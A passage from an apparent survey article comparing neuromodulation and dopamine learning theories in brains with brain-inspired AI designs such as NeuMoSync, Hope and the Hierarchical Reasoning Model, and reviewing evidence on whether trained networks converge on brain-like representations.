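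A more striking test concerns forgetting. If a tone stops bringing sugar, a mouse soon stops licking at it, but it relearns quickly when the sugar returns, so the memory must have survived. According to ANCCR, the animal has stored how often the tone comes before a reward, and it can revise this record only when a reward arrives. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones each brought sugar half the time, then stopped rewarding the first. Mice that still got sugar after the second tone later relearned the first as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of reward protected the memory. The memory also faded when the rewards for the second tone did not begin until days after the mice had stopped licking at the first. This is hard to explain if whether a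 memory survives depends on what the animal believes while the tone goes unrewarded.

Other results favour prediction errors. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards besides those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. In both cases the original cue preceded a smaller share of all rewards, so a learner that only looked back from rewards should have downgraded it both times. Temporal-difference learning can explain the different results, because unannounced rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so the cue signals a smaller improvement. A defender of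 the theory argues in The Transmitter that it is a broad family of models and that its critics tested only simple members. This is fair, but a family broad enough to fit any result would not predict much.

A third view comes from *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, in which researchers triggered dopamine bursts in rats that were learning which events follow which. The rats linked cues to the particular events that came next, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves, as they would have if the bursts had acted as δ. Dopamine may therefore teach an animal what to expect as well as how good it will be.

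Neither main theory explains all of these experiments well, and supporters of each have done much of the work in their own laboratories. Who is right matters less for whether a program could do dopamine's job, because ANCCR is also an algorithm and has been tested on a computer. The two sides disagree about which number dopamine represents and when the brain uses it.

### Doya's four settings

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya extended the comparison to three more neuromodulators. *Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning* summarises his proposal, which matches each chemical to a quantity familiar to programmers.

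| Chemical | Proposed role | Quantity in a program |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Signals errors in predicted reward | δ |
| Serotonin | Balances near rewards against distant ones | γ |
| Noradrenaline | Balances exploring against sticking to the best-known option | β |
| Acetylcholine | Controls how fast new experience changes memory | α |

The quantity β belongs to a common rule for choosing between actions, where Q(a) is the reward expected from action a:

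chance of choosing a = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. If two actions have expected rewards of 1 and 2, a learner with β = 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time and so keeps trying the other. With β = 5, it picks the better one 99% of the time.

Dopamine has the strongest support of the four, even allowing for the dispute. The case for serotonin looks weaker than it did. Campbell and colleagues trace γ to the circuit that drives the dopamine neurons, and Masset and colleagues found that each neuron has a fairly stable γ of its own, which seems inconsistent with a single adjustable γ for the whole brain. Masset and colleagues leave open the possibility that serotonin affects which of those neurons most influence a choice.

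Acetylcholine isn't the only candidate for setting the learning rate. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* presents a model in which the brain's main source of noradrenaline helps to set α, raising it when the world becomes less predictable. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* reports that methamphetamine, which raises both dopamine and noradrenaline, changed how strongly surprises adjusted the learning rate. This doesn't rule out acetylcholine, since raising two other chemicals doesn't test what acetylcholine does. The zebrafish that gave up swimming after repeated failure loosely fit Doya's idea about noradrenaline and exploration, because they abandoned a strategy that had stopped working, but they became passive instead of exploring.

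So the evidence supports Doya's list of quantities better than his assignment of one chemical to each. Brains seem to adjust something like a learning rate and a time horizon, but they use several chemicals and circuits to do it.

### A multiplier on a unit's input

Many neuromodulators change how strongly a neuron responds to whatever else reaches it. Neuroscientists call this gain modulation, and in an artificial unit it takes one extra number, g:

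output = *f*(g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) + b)

Suppose *f* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, b is zero, and two units receive total inputs of 0.5 and −0.5. With g = 1, their outputs are 0.62 and 0.38. With g = 4, they are 0.88 and 0.12. The higher gain increases the difference between the outputs without changing any weight. Raising β similarly increases the difference between the probabilities of choosing two actions.

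A program can make the gain slow and widespread as well. It can store the level of a chemical, m, and update it at every step:

m ← λm + release

gᵢ = 1 + kᵢm

If λ is 0.99, the level takes about 69 steps to fall by half. Each unit i has its own sensitivity kᵢ, which represents its receptors and may be negative, so one chemical can excite some units and quieten others. Modelling the crab's peptides requires a slightly different formula, because they switch on an electrical current, which is closer to a change in b than in g. Modelling the fly's tyramine would require making k for dopamine depend on the level of tyramine. None of this is difficult to program, and engineers have built networks with artificial neuromodulators. It is much harder to find out how many such levels a brain has and what each one does.

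Hunger and thirst can work as multipliers too. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sugar juice and another with disgustingly salty water. When the researchers put the rats into a state of salt deprivation for the first time in their lives, the animals went straight to the salt lever. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this, because the rats had never found the salt rewarding. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies it by the current need:

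V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

A change in the body then changes every preference at once, with no new learning. The paper's evidence from neurons is limited to a reanalysis of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey. Some responded more to signs of juice and others to signs of banana.

### Attention and gates in transformers

Transformers are full of multipliers. In attention, the share that one position draws from another multiplies the values it receives. Many transformers also contain gates, which multiply one set of activations by another:

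output = (W₁x) × *f*(W₂x)

Here x is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and the program multiplies the two results number by number. Where the second result is near zero, the gate blocks the first. The same weights can therefore give different results in different contexts, as with a neuromodulator.

The similarity is limited. A transformer recalculates its gates and attention shares for every token, and each gate affects one unit at one position. A neuromodulator can outlast the event that triggered its release and reach a large part of the brain, as the worm's monoamines do. Gates also depend only on the input and the weights, whereas the brain receives signals of hunger and tiredness from the body.

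The closest thing to a slow, general signal in a language model is probably the text itself. An instruction to be cautious at the start of a conversation can influence every later word, because the model can draw on it each time it produces one. The instruction works somewhat like a mood that lasts as long as the conversation. Another candidate is the temperature, a number that the program divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by before it picks one. The temperature equals 1/β, but a developer or user usually sets it, and the network can't raise it when its answers start to go wrong.

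Neuromodulators also affect learning, and the best counterpart to this role is in training. When developers train a language model with rewards, they commonly compare the reward for each answer with an expected reward, such as the average over several attempts at the same problem. The difference multiplies the change to every weight, much as a burst of dopamine reaches many synapses at once. However, backpropagation also computes a separate direction for each weight, which a chemical spreading through tissue could not do by itself. Developers normally switch this signal off after training, while an animal's dopamine neurons keep responding to surprises throughout its life.

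## Does adding neuromodulation or slow timescales improve AI systems?

Several research groups have added artificial neuromodulators to neural networks, or made some parts of a network change more slowly than others, and measured whether the network learned better. A higher score alone doesn't show that the brain-inspired part caused the improvement, because new parts usually add computation too. Experiments are more informative when researchers remove only that part, or compare it with a plain method that uses about as much computation.

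### The case for a third axis

Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks have only two of the three things that let a brain learn. The networks have activity and connections that change with experience, but they lack anything like the chemicals that control when, where and how much the connections change. Li and colleagues call this chemical control a third axis of learning. In ordinary training, every weight follows the same rule to reduce the same loss. The researchers think this uniformity causes much of the trouble networks have in learning new tasks without overwriting old ones.

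Their remedy is a second network that monitors the first and sends it signals. In the simplest version, a weight changes according to

change in weight = f(sending unit, receiving unit) × M

where f depends on how active the two connected units have been, and M is a signal that the second network broadcasts to a region or to the whole system. When M is near zero, the experience leaves no trace. A 2025 proposal by Jie Mei, Srikanth Ramaswamy and others, which Li and colleagues cite, also looks to the interplay of several neuromodulators for ways to help networks keep learning.

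Li and colleagues report no experiments. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether such signals help on large, realistic datasets or how many different signals a network needs, so they have little basis for calling neuromodulation "a necessary step" for AI. "Missing" is also an exaggeration, because Adam, a standard training method, already adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Li and colleagues reply that Adam relies only on statistics about past gradients and ignores the network's wider state. That is a real difference, but only experiments can show whether it matters.

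### NeuMoSync

The most detailed of these experiments is in *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), which uses ordinary image classifiers and standard backpropagation. In an earlier example, from 2024, Julia Costacurta and colleagues used a separate network to rescale the connections of a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself).

A small controller reads the current image and a short description of every unit in the main network. The description covers the unit's position, its recent activity and four numbers that training adjusts. The controller then sends each unit four signals, a, b, c and d:

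w = aθ + bφ

output = f(w · z) + d

Here z is the unit's input and θ is its current weights. φ is a slow copy of those weights, which the program updates by the rule φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ, so it takes about 700 updates to move halfway to a new value. The signals a and b set how much the unit relies on its current weights and on the slow copy. The signal c changes the curve *f* by setting how much of a negative total the unit lets through, and d shifts the result up or down.

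Razavi Rohani and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains on one task after another gradually gets worse at learning anything new. In their hardest test, the network had to memorise random labels for 1,200 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. It went through the photographs 50 times before moving on to a new random set, for 100 tasks in all. Other tests shuffled the labels of whole classes, scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits (MNIST), or kept introducing new kinds of object.

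The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The four standard methods include one that resets units when they stop being useful. ANML, an earlier design, also has a neuromodulatory network, which switches parts of the main network's activity on and off.

| Series of tasks | NeuMoSync | Best of four standard methods | ANML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 14.3 |
| Random labels, MNIST | 58.7 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
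| Shuffled labels, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 30.4 |
| Scrambled pixels, MNIST | 74.4 | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| New classes, CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 80.1 |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 | 84.3 | 88.2 |

The large gains are all in memorising random labels. ANML did very badly at this but slightly better than NeuMoSync at learning new classes, so having a neuromodulatory network does little to guarantee good performance. ANML's network trains in advance on many similar tasks and then stays frozen, which may explain its poor results on random labels.

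NeuMoSync improved with practice on random labels, which is surprising because the labels in one task carry no information about those in the next. When the researchers reset the network before each task, it learned more slowly than at least three of the four standard methods, on both the photographs and the digits. When it kept what it had learned from earlier tasks, it learned faster than all four, apparently because it had picked up a general way of memorising.

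The ablations, which remove one part at a time, suggest that the controller matters. When Razavi Rohani and colleagues removed it and let each unit learn its own fixed values for a, b, c and d, performance dropped sharply, so adjustable settings alone aren't enough. Of the four signals, a was the most important and d the least. The controller also has to apply the same function to every unit. NeuMoSync averaged 63 to 65% on random CIFAR-10 labels with two designs of shared function, but reached only 47.5% with a controller that did not share its weights.

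A plain vision transformer, however, averaged 60.4% on the same test without modulation. The four standard methods ran on a simple two-layer network, so much of NeuMoSync's lead over them may come from that network being a poor choice for this test. Modulation made a clearer difference in the last tenth of the tasks, where the plain transformer fell to 47.2% while NeuMoSync averaged 69.3%. Adding the controller to a vision transformer also prevented most of the decline, which is better evidence for modulation than the figures in the table.

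NeuMoSync helps less with forgetting. Razavi Rohani and colleagues combined it with replay, in which the network keeps training on stored examples from earlier tasks. After a series of tasks that introduced new Tiny ImageNet classes, the combination scored 41.0% on the old tasks, compared with 32.2% for replay alone. A specialised method called HAT scored 51.6% but was much worse at learning new tasks.

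The largest network they tested, a ResNet-50 with about 26 million weights, is tiny compared with a language model. The controller roughly doubled that network's running time, from 165 to 331 milliseconds per batch of images, although it added only about 5% to the arithmetic. All the methods made the same number of passes through the images, so a plain network that trained for as long as NeuMoSync might have closed some of the gap. None of the rival methods clearly lost plasticity in the larger networks, probably because those networks had spare capacity. NeuMoSync still learned faster, but loss of plasticity, the problem it solves best, may matter less as networks grow.

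NeuMoSync also has little in common with a slow chemical. Its signals change with every image, much like the gates in a transformer. Only the copy of the weights changes slowly, but if the program updates it at every training step, about 2% of its original contents remain after the 3,750 steps of a random-label task on CIFAR-10. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for coordinating a network's units centrally than for using slow signals.

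### Raising the gain when the network is unsure

Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, tested a simpler signal that does linger. They modelled it on noradrenaline, which makes neurons more responsive when something unexpected happens. They wanted to reduce the "stability gap", a sudden drop in a network's accuracy on old tasks when it starts learning a new one. The accuracy usually recovers, but a system in use could make serious mistakes before then. The drop occurs even when the network keeps training on all the old data, so it isn't simply due to forgetting.

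After each training step, the program updates a gain g:

g ← γg + (1 − γ)g₀ + ηH

H is the network's uncertainty, which is highest when the network gives every possible answer the same probability. The constant η sets how strongly uncertainty raises the gain, g, and γ sets how slowly the gain returns to its baseline, g₀. The network multiplies its weights by g whenever it processes an input. Because g also enters the gradient calculation, doubling g makes each change to the multiplied weights four times as large. High uncertainty therefore speeds up learning until the gain returns to its baseline.

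The table shows the largest drop in accuracy on old tasks, as an average percentage. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, keeps the weights moving partly in the direction of earlier steps.

| Test | Changing gain | Plain gradient descent | With momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digits, MNIST | 1.7 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 42.5 | 31.0 |
| New classes, mini-ImageNet | 30.0 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
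| Rotated digits, MNIST | 5.4 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Changing image types, CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 25.6 |

Both the changing gain and plain gradient descent did much better than momentum and Adam. Momentum seems to cause much of their poor results, because it carries the weights too far in the old direction when the task changes. The CIFAR-10 test was the only one where the changing gain beat plain gradient descent by clearly more than the variation between runs.

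Plain gradient descent, though, ended with lower accuracy than the changing gain in all five tests, including 43.0% against 48.3% on mini-ImageNet. Adam finished slightly ahead of the changing gain in three tests, so the advantage of the changing gain is that it comes close to Adam's final accuracy with smaller drops during training.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also tested whether larger learning steps would have been enough without a gain. They used the same uncertainty signal to raise the learning rate directly, matching the gain's effect on the size of each step. This version learned new digits well but had the largest drops of any they compared. A constant gain led to small drops but slower learning. So it seems to matter that the gain changes how the network processes its inputs as well as how fast it learns.

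This is good evidence that one detail borrowed from the brain is useful, but it comes from a single test on handwritten digits. The main experiments also gave the network access to all its old data to separate these drops from other kinds of forgetting. Other researchers have found stability gaps in large language models, but Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers.

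### Weights that change at different rates

A slow signal can control when a network learns, but engineers can also make some of the network's weights change slowly. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut suggested combining fast and slow weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) extends the idea to language models.

They compare a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before an injury but can't form new long-term memories. Behrouz and colleagues treat a transformer's attention, which responds to every new token, and the fixed weights of its other layers as two extreme rates of change, and add several rates in between. Their "continuum memory system" is a chain of blocks, each of which updates its weights θ once every C tokens:

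θ ← θ − the sum of η · ∂L/∂θ over the last C tokens

If one block has C = 500 and another has C = 2,000, the faster block changes 20 times over 10,000 tokens and the slower one changes five times. The faster block picks up new information quickly but soon overwrites it. By then the slower block may have stored the same information, and it can help restore it.

Behrouz and colleagues say that brain waves inspired the design, since fast waves occur while the brain processes sensations and slow ones help it consolidate memories. The resemblance is loose, because brain waves are rhythms in the activity of neurons, whereas the blocks differ in how often their weights change.

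Their full model, called Hope, combines the memory system with another component that changes its own learning rule as it processes text. They trained a version with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. But Titans, the team's earlier design, had already reached 56.8%.

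Most of Hope's lead over the transformer seems to come from parts other than the multi-rate memory. Removing that memory lowered the score by only 0.8 points, while freezing one part of the self-modifying component after training lowered it by 3.0.

For a cleaner comparison, Behrouz and colleagues also tested a transformer in which they replaced only the fixed layers with multi-rate blocks. The models had to find facts hidden in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. On the easiest task, the modified transformer found the fact every time, while the ordinary one succeeded 76 to 89% of the time. In the 15 harder comparisons, the modified version scored higher in eight, lower in six and the same in one, with most differences under two points. Adding several rates of change therefore did little to help the model find facts in a long text. Hope itself, which has no standard attention, was much worse than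 a transformer at some tasks of this kind.

The multi-rate blocks helped much more when a model had to learn several things in sequence. To test this, Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They gave ordinary versions the same extra training for comparison. In one test, the models learned to translate from two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, using only material in their input. The ordinary model coped when it learned either language alone, but its performance collapsed when it learned one after the other. A version with three additional levels of memory did almost as well with both languages as the ordinary model had done with each alone.

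So the slow parts help with the problem that Behrouz and colleagues built them to solve, in a language model of useful size. It is less clear whether they are the most efficient solution. The researchers did not compare Hope with Cartridges, a promising rival, because Hope uses more memory and the two methods' resource demands are hard to compare. They also built a training method with fast and slow momentum, but warn that it may take too much computing for larger networks.

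The design is also difficult to extend beyond text. A language model can keep learning during use by comparing each new word with its prediction, but an image classifier in use doesn't receive the correct labels. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the self-modifying component to images, explains that adding the multi-rate memory would require choosing an extra learning objective.

### A fast module and a slow one

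The Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted far more public attention than any of these designs. Sapient, a Singapore company, released the model in June 2025 with only 27 million weights, and said that the brain's use of several timescales had inspired it. A slow module plans, a fast one works out the details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state. The model then proposes an answer and decides whether to stop or feed the answer back in and try again.

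Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test where a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed much of this result, reporting that HRM solved 32% of the hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize then tested whether the two modules were responsible for the system's performance by replacing them with an ordinary transformer of the same size and keeping the rest of the system. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of the original. When each model had only one attempt at an answer, they did equally well. The two-module version also used more computing, which may account for some of the gap.

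The repeated attempts mattered much more. Allowing the model to revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using repeated attempts during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single attempt, even when both had only one attempt on the test.

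The loop of repeated refinement doesn't need separate fast and slow modules, and engineers had already combined it with a transformer in a design called the Universal Transformer. A defender of the brain-inspired account could still point out that the cortex is full of loops too, and that they may well be useful in AI.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed from this work later in 2025, makes the two modules look even less important. ARC Prize describes it as a single network that repeatedly improves its answer, and reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million weights. Some of its success also comes from ordinary engineering. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that generating 1,000 answers and taking a vote added almost 11 points to its score.

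Neither model reasons about unfamiliar puzzles in the way its scores might suggest. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model trains on the worked examples from the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on only those examples, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31% on the public set. The model uses each puzzle's identification number to determine which rule to apply, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data. The Tiny Recursive Model also depends on these numbers, and gets every puzzle wrong when researchers replace them with blank or random ones.

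Later work on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model has kept this approach. *How to Train Your HRM* looks for better ways to split training between general practice and the specific puzzles in the test, and in the last stage trains a specialised model for each puzzle. Such training may well raise scores, but higher scores would not come close to showing that a large, general-purpose model would benefit from separate fast and slow modules.

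## Do trained networks come to resemble brains unprompted?

The designers of NeuMoSync and Hope deliberately borrowed from the brain. Most AI developers don't, but their networks might come to resemble brains anyway, because both have to make sense of the same world. Researchers call this convergence.

Edge detection is the classic example. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe small patches of nature photographs with as few active units as possible. The units became detectors for edges at particular places and angles, much like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the cat's visual cortex. The first layers of image-recognition networks develop similar detectors without being programmed to. Photographs are full of edges, so edge detectors are an efficient way to describe them.

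### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to neural networks in general. It argues that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on one shared model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who know the world only by its shadows on a cave wall. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same event, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text could both infer the reality behind them.

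Their main reason is that few representations work well for many different tasks, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best option, and networks in general tend to settle on simple ones.

For one family of learning methods, which learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't, Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. With enough data, such a network represents two things, a and b, so that

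similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

If red and orange appear together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4, or about 1.4. Photographs and text that record the same events share the same probabilities, so they should lead to the same similarities. This seems to be true of colours. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement of colours from pictures as from text, and both resembled how people perceive colour.

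The proof only works if each photograph or sentence preserves everything about the event, and real photographs and sentences lose some of it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not capture the experience of a solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech.

To test the hypothesis, researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

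Later tests suggest that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more pictures. With 15 million, the score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored at least 0.35 on large collections. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car as a picture's nearest neighbour because there are no better candidates. In a large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement held steady.

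Some of the apparent convergence may also come from how researchers measure it. Larger networks have wider layers, which can raise similarity scores by chance, and more layers, which gives researchers more pairs to choose the best match from. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the data to see what scores unrelated representations would get, and corrected for this. After the correction, items still had similar close neighbours across networks, but the evidence that the networks' overall arrangements were converging largely disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider the question open.

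Researchers also disagree about whether better language models keep moving closer to vision networks. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models with higher reasoning scores were no longer closer. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clear and informative. With detailed captions written by people, a language model's match with a vision network correlated at 0.66 with its score on a general-knowledge exam. The match did not correlate significantly with the model's mathematics score, so a model may become much better at mathematics without converging any further.

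### How researchers measure the match with a brain

These tests compare machines with one another, and machines could converge on something quite unlike a brain. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains also approximate the shared model of reality, larger and more versatile networks should match brains better.

Researchers usually test this with linear regression, the method behind the comparisons with monkeys' neurons. The formula they fit is

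predicted brain activity = W × network activity + b

W is a table of weights and b is a constant. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity for new stimuli. No network could reach a correlation of 1, because brain recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate the best achievable score, often by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's, and divide the network's score by it. If a network scores 0.3 and other people's brains score 0.4, the network's adjusted score is 0.75. An adjusted score of 1 means the network predicts a person's brain activity about as well as other people's brains do, which may be far from perfect.

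The other common method, representational similarity analysis, compares which stimuli each system represents as alike, rather than predicting the recordings. Suppose the stimuli are pictures of a brown dog, a grey wolf and a grey teapot. For each pair of pictures, researchers calculate the difference between the two activity patterns in each system as one minus their correlation. The numbers below are invented.

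| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Dog and teapot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wolf and teapot | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The brain and Network A both separate the animals from the teapot, and the correlation between their columns is 0.96. Network B mostly sorts by colour, and its correlation with the brain is −0.26. A real study needs far more than three pairs, and 102 stimuli give 5,151 pairs.

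The methods can give different results. If a few of Network B's units do distinguish animals from objects, regression can give those units large weights and the rest weights near zero, so Network B might predict the brain quite well. Basic similarity analysis weights all units equally, so Network B would still score low.

### Language models and the language network

*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, from Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT, gives the most direct evidence for convergence. The researchers selected some sentences and pictures that different networks represent similarly, and others on which the networks disagree. The networks matched brains better on the stimuli they agreed on. Chen and Bonner (2024) reported a similar result for vision in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*. They compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions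 from the representations of varied networks, and the dimensions that many networks shared were the ones that matched the brain.

But the match doesn't keep growing as language models improve. The brain's language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side, that respond strongly to language but not to music or arithmetic. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared this network with eight language models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested copies of each model from 34 points in its training against five sets of brain recordings. To make the test harder, they predicted brain activity for new topics or stories, which halved the scores in one dataset.

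The match rose sharply early in training, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and then levelled off, though training continued to about 300 billion. It followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than it followed their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like when AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from each.

Even untrained models with random weights matched the brain about half as well as trained ones, largely because their design combines information from several words. Learning about the same world can't explain that part of the match.

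AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with the reading times of 180 people. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, and early in training, the words the models predicted poorly tended to be the ones people read slowly. This relation weakened as the models became better than people at guessing the next word.

Other research finds that size matters little beyond a certain point. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights are enough to predict brain responses to stories. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found no systematic improvement between about 7 billion and 14 billion weights. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) gives size a larger role. It compared 17 models with the brain activity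 of people listening to an audiobook and found that earlier layers matched earlier brain responses. This shared order depended on a model's size and on how much text it could use as context.

The plateau may simply reflect how specialized the language network is. People with damage limited to these regions can lose their language but still reason and do mathematics, so the regions may do little that a model's reasoning could match. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing more capable models with other parts of the brain.

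The match doesn't seem to be a mere by-product, though. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to lose their resemblance to brain recordings while still predicting text. These models did worse on language tests than comparison models that kept the resemblance.

### Vision networks past human accuracy

In vision, the match between networks and brains may even have declined. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with how well they predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. The two rose together until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted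 the neurons less well.

They found the same reversal with newer recordings and hundreds of networks, 111 of which recognised objects about as accurately as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that did better than people, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks also matched the monkeys' neurons better. This shows that networks can be made more brain-like, but these networks needed human guidance.

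Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. In a simplified form, the match followed

match = E − A × X^(−α)

where X is the amount of training data or computing, E is the level at which the match stops improving, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in X would halve the remaining distance to E, so each one would add less than the last. E need not be anywhere near a perfect match.

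Architecture mattered mainly when training was short. CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired loops, did well after very little training, while vision transformers started badly but could later overtake it. Different designs ended up with similar scores, as convergence predicts. But when Gokce and colleagues also trained networks directly on brain recordings, the match usually improved further, with no clear limit in the data they had. So networks can still become more brain-like, but more of the usual training no longer makes them so.

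### What a high score can miss

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that predicting brain activity is a poor test of whether a network works like a brain. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and the texture of its fur nearly always appear together, so a network that recognises cats by their fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to their shape. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, and point out that networks often behave differently from people in such experiments.

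Several neuroscientists replied that networks are still the best models available, because they can predict responses to any picture and no rival theory can. Others said the failures count only against particular networks, since neural networks can express many different theories of vision. Both replies are good reasons to keep using networks in neuroscience, but neither shows that a network with a high score uses the same method as the brain. The networks that relied on watermarks illustrate why a high score isn't enough to show this.

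High prediction scores may also be too easy to achieve. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. With regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did. Networks with very different designs and training did about equally well.

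The researchers then tried a stricter test. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. A layer that really corresponds to a region should have the same pattern of resemblances. Even the highest-scoring networks often failed to reproduce it. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can be useful for predicting brain activity without being a good model of how the brain computes.

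Language research has a similar problem. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust* (2026) found that language models predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. But the layers that predicted it best were not the ones the researchers would have expected if the match came from predicting words or compressing information. The match may come mostly from word meanings that brains and models both represent, perhaps in quite different ways.

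### The grid-cell dispute

A more specific resemblance might be harder to explain away. Each grid cell, in a region next to the hippocampus, fires whenever an animal reaches any point in a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. This looked like strong evidence of convergence, because a triangular lattice is unlikely to arise by accident.

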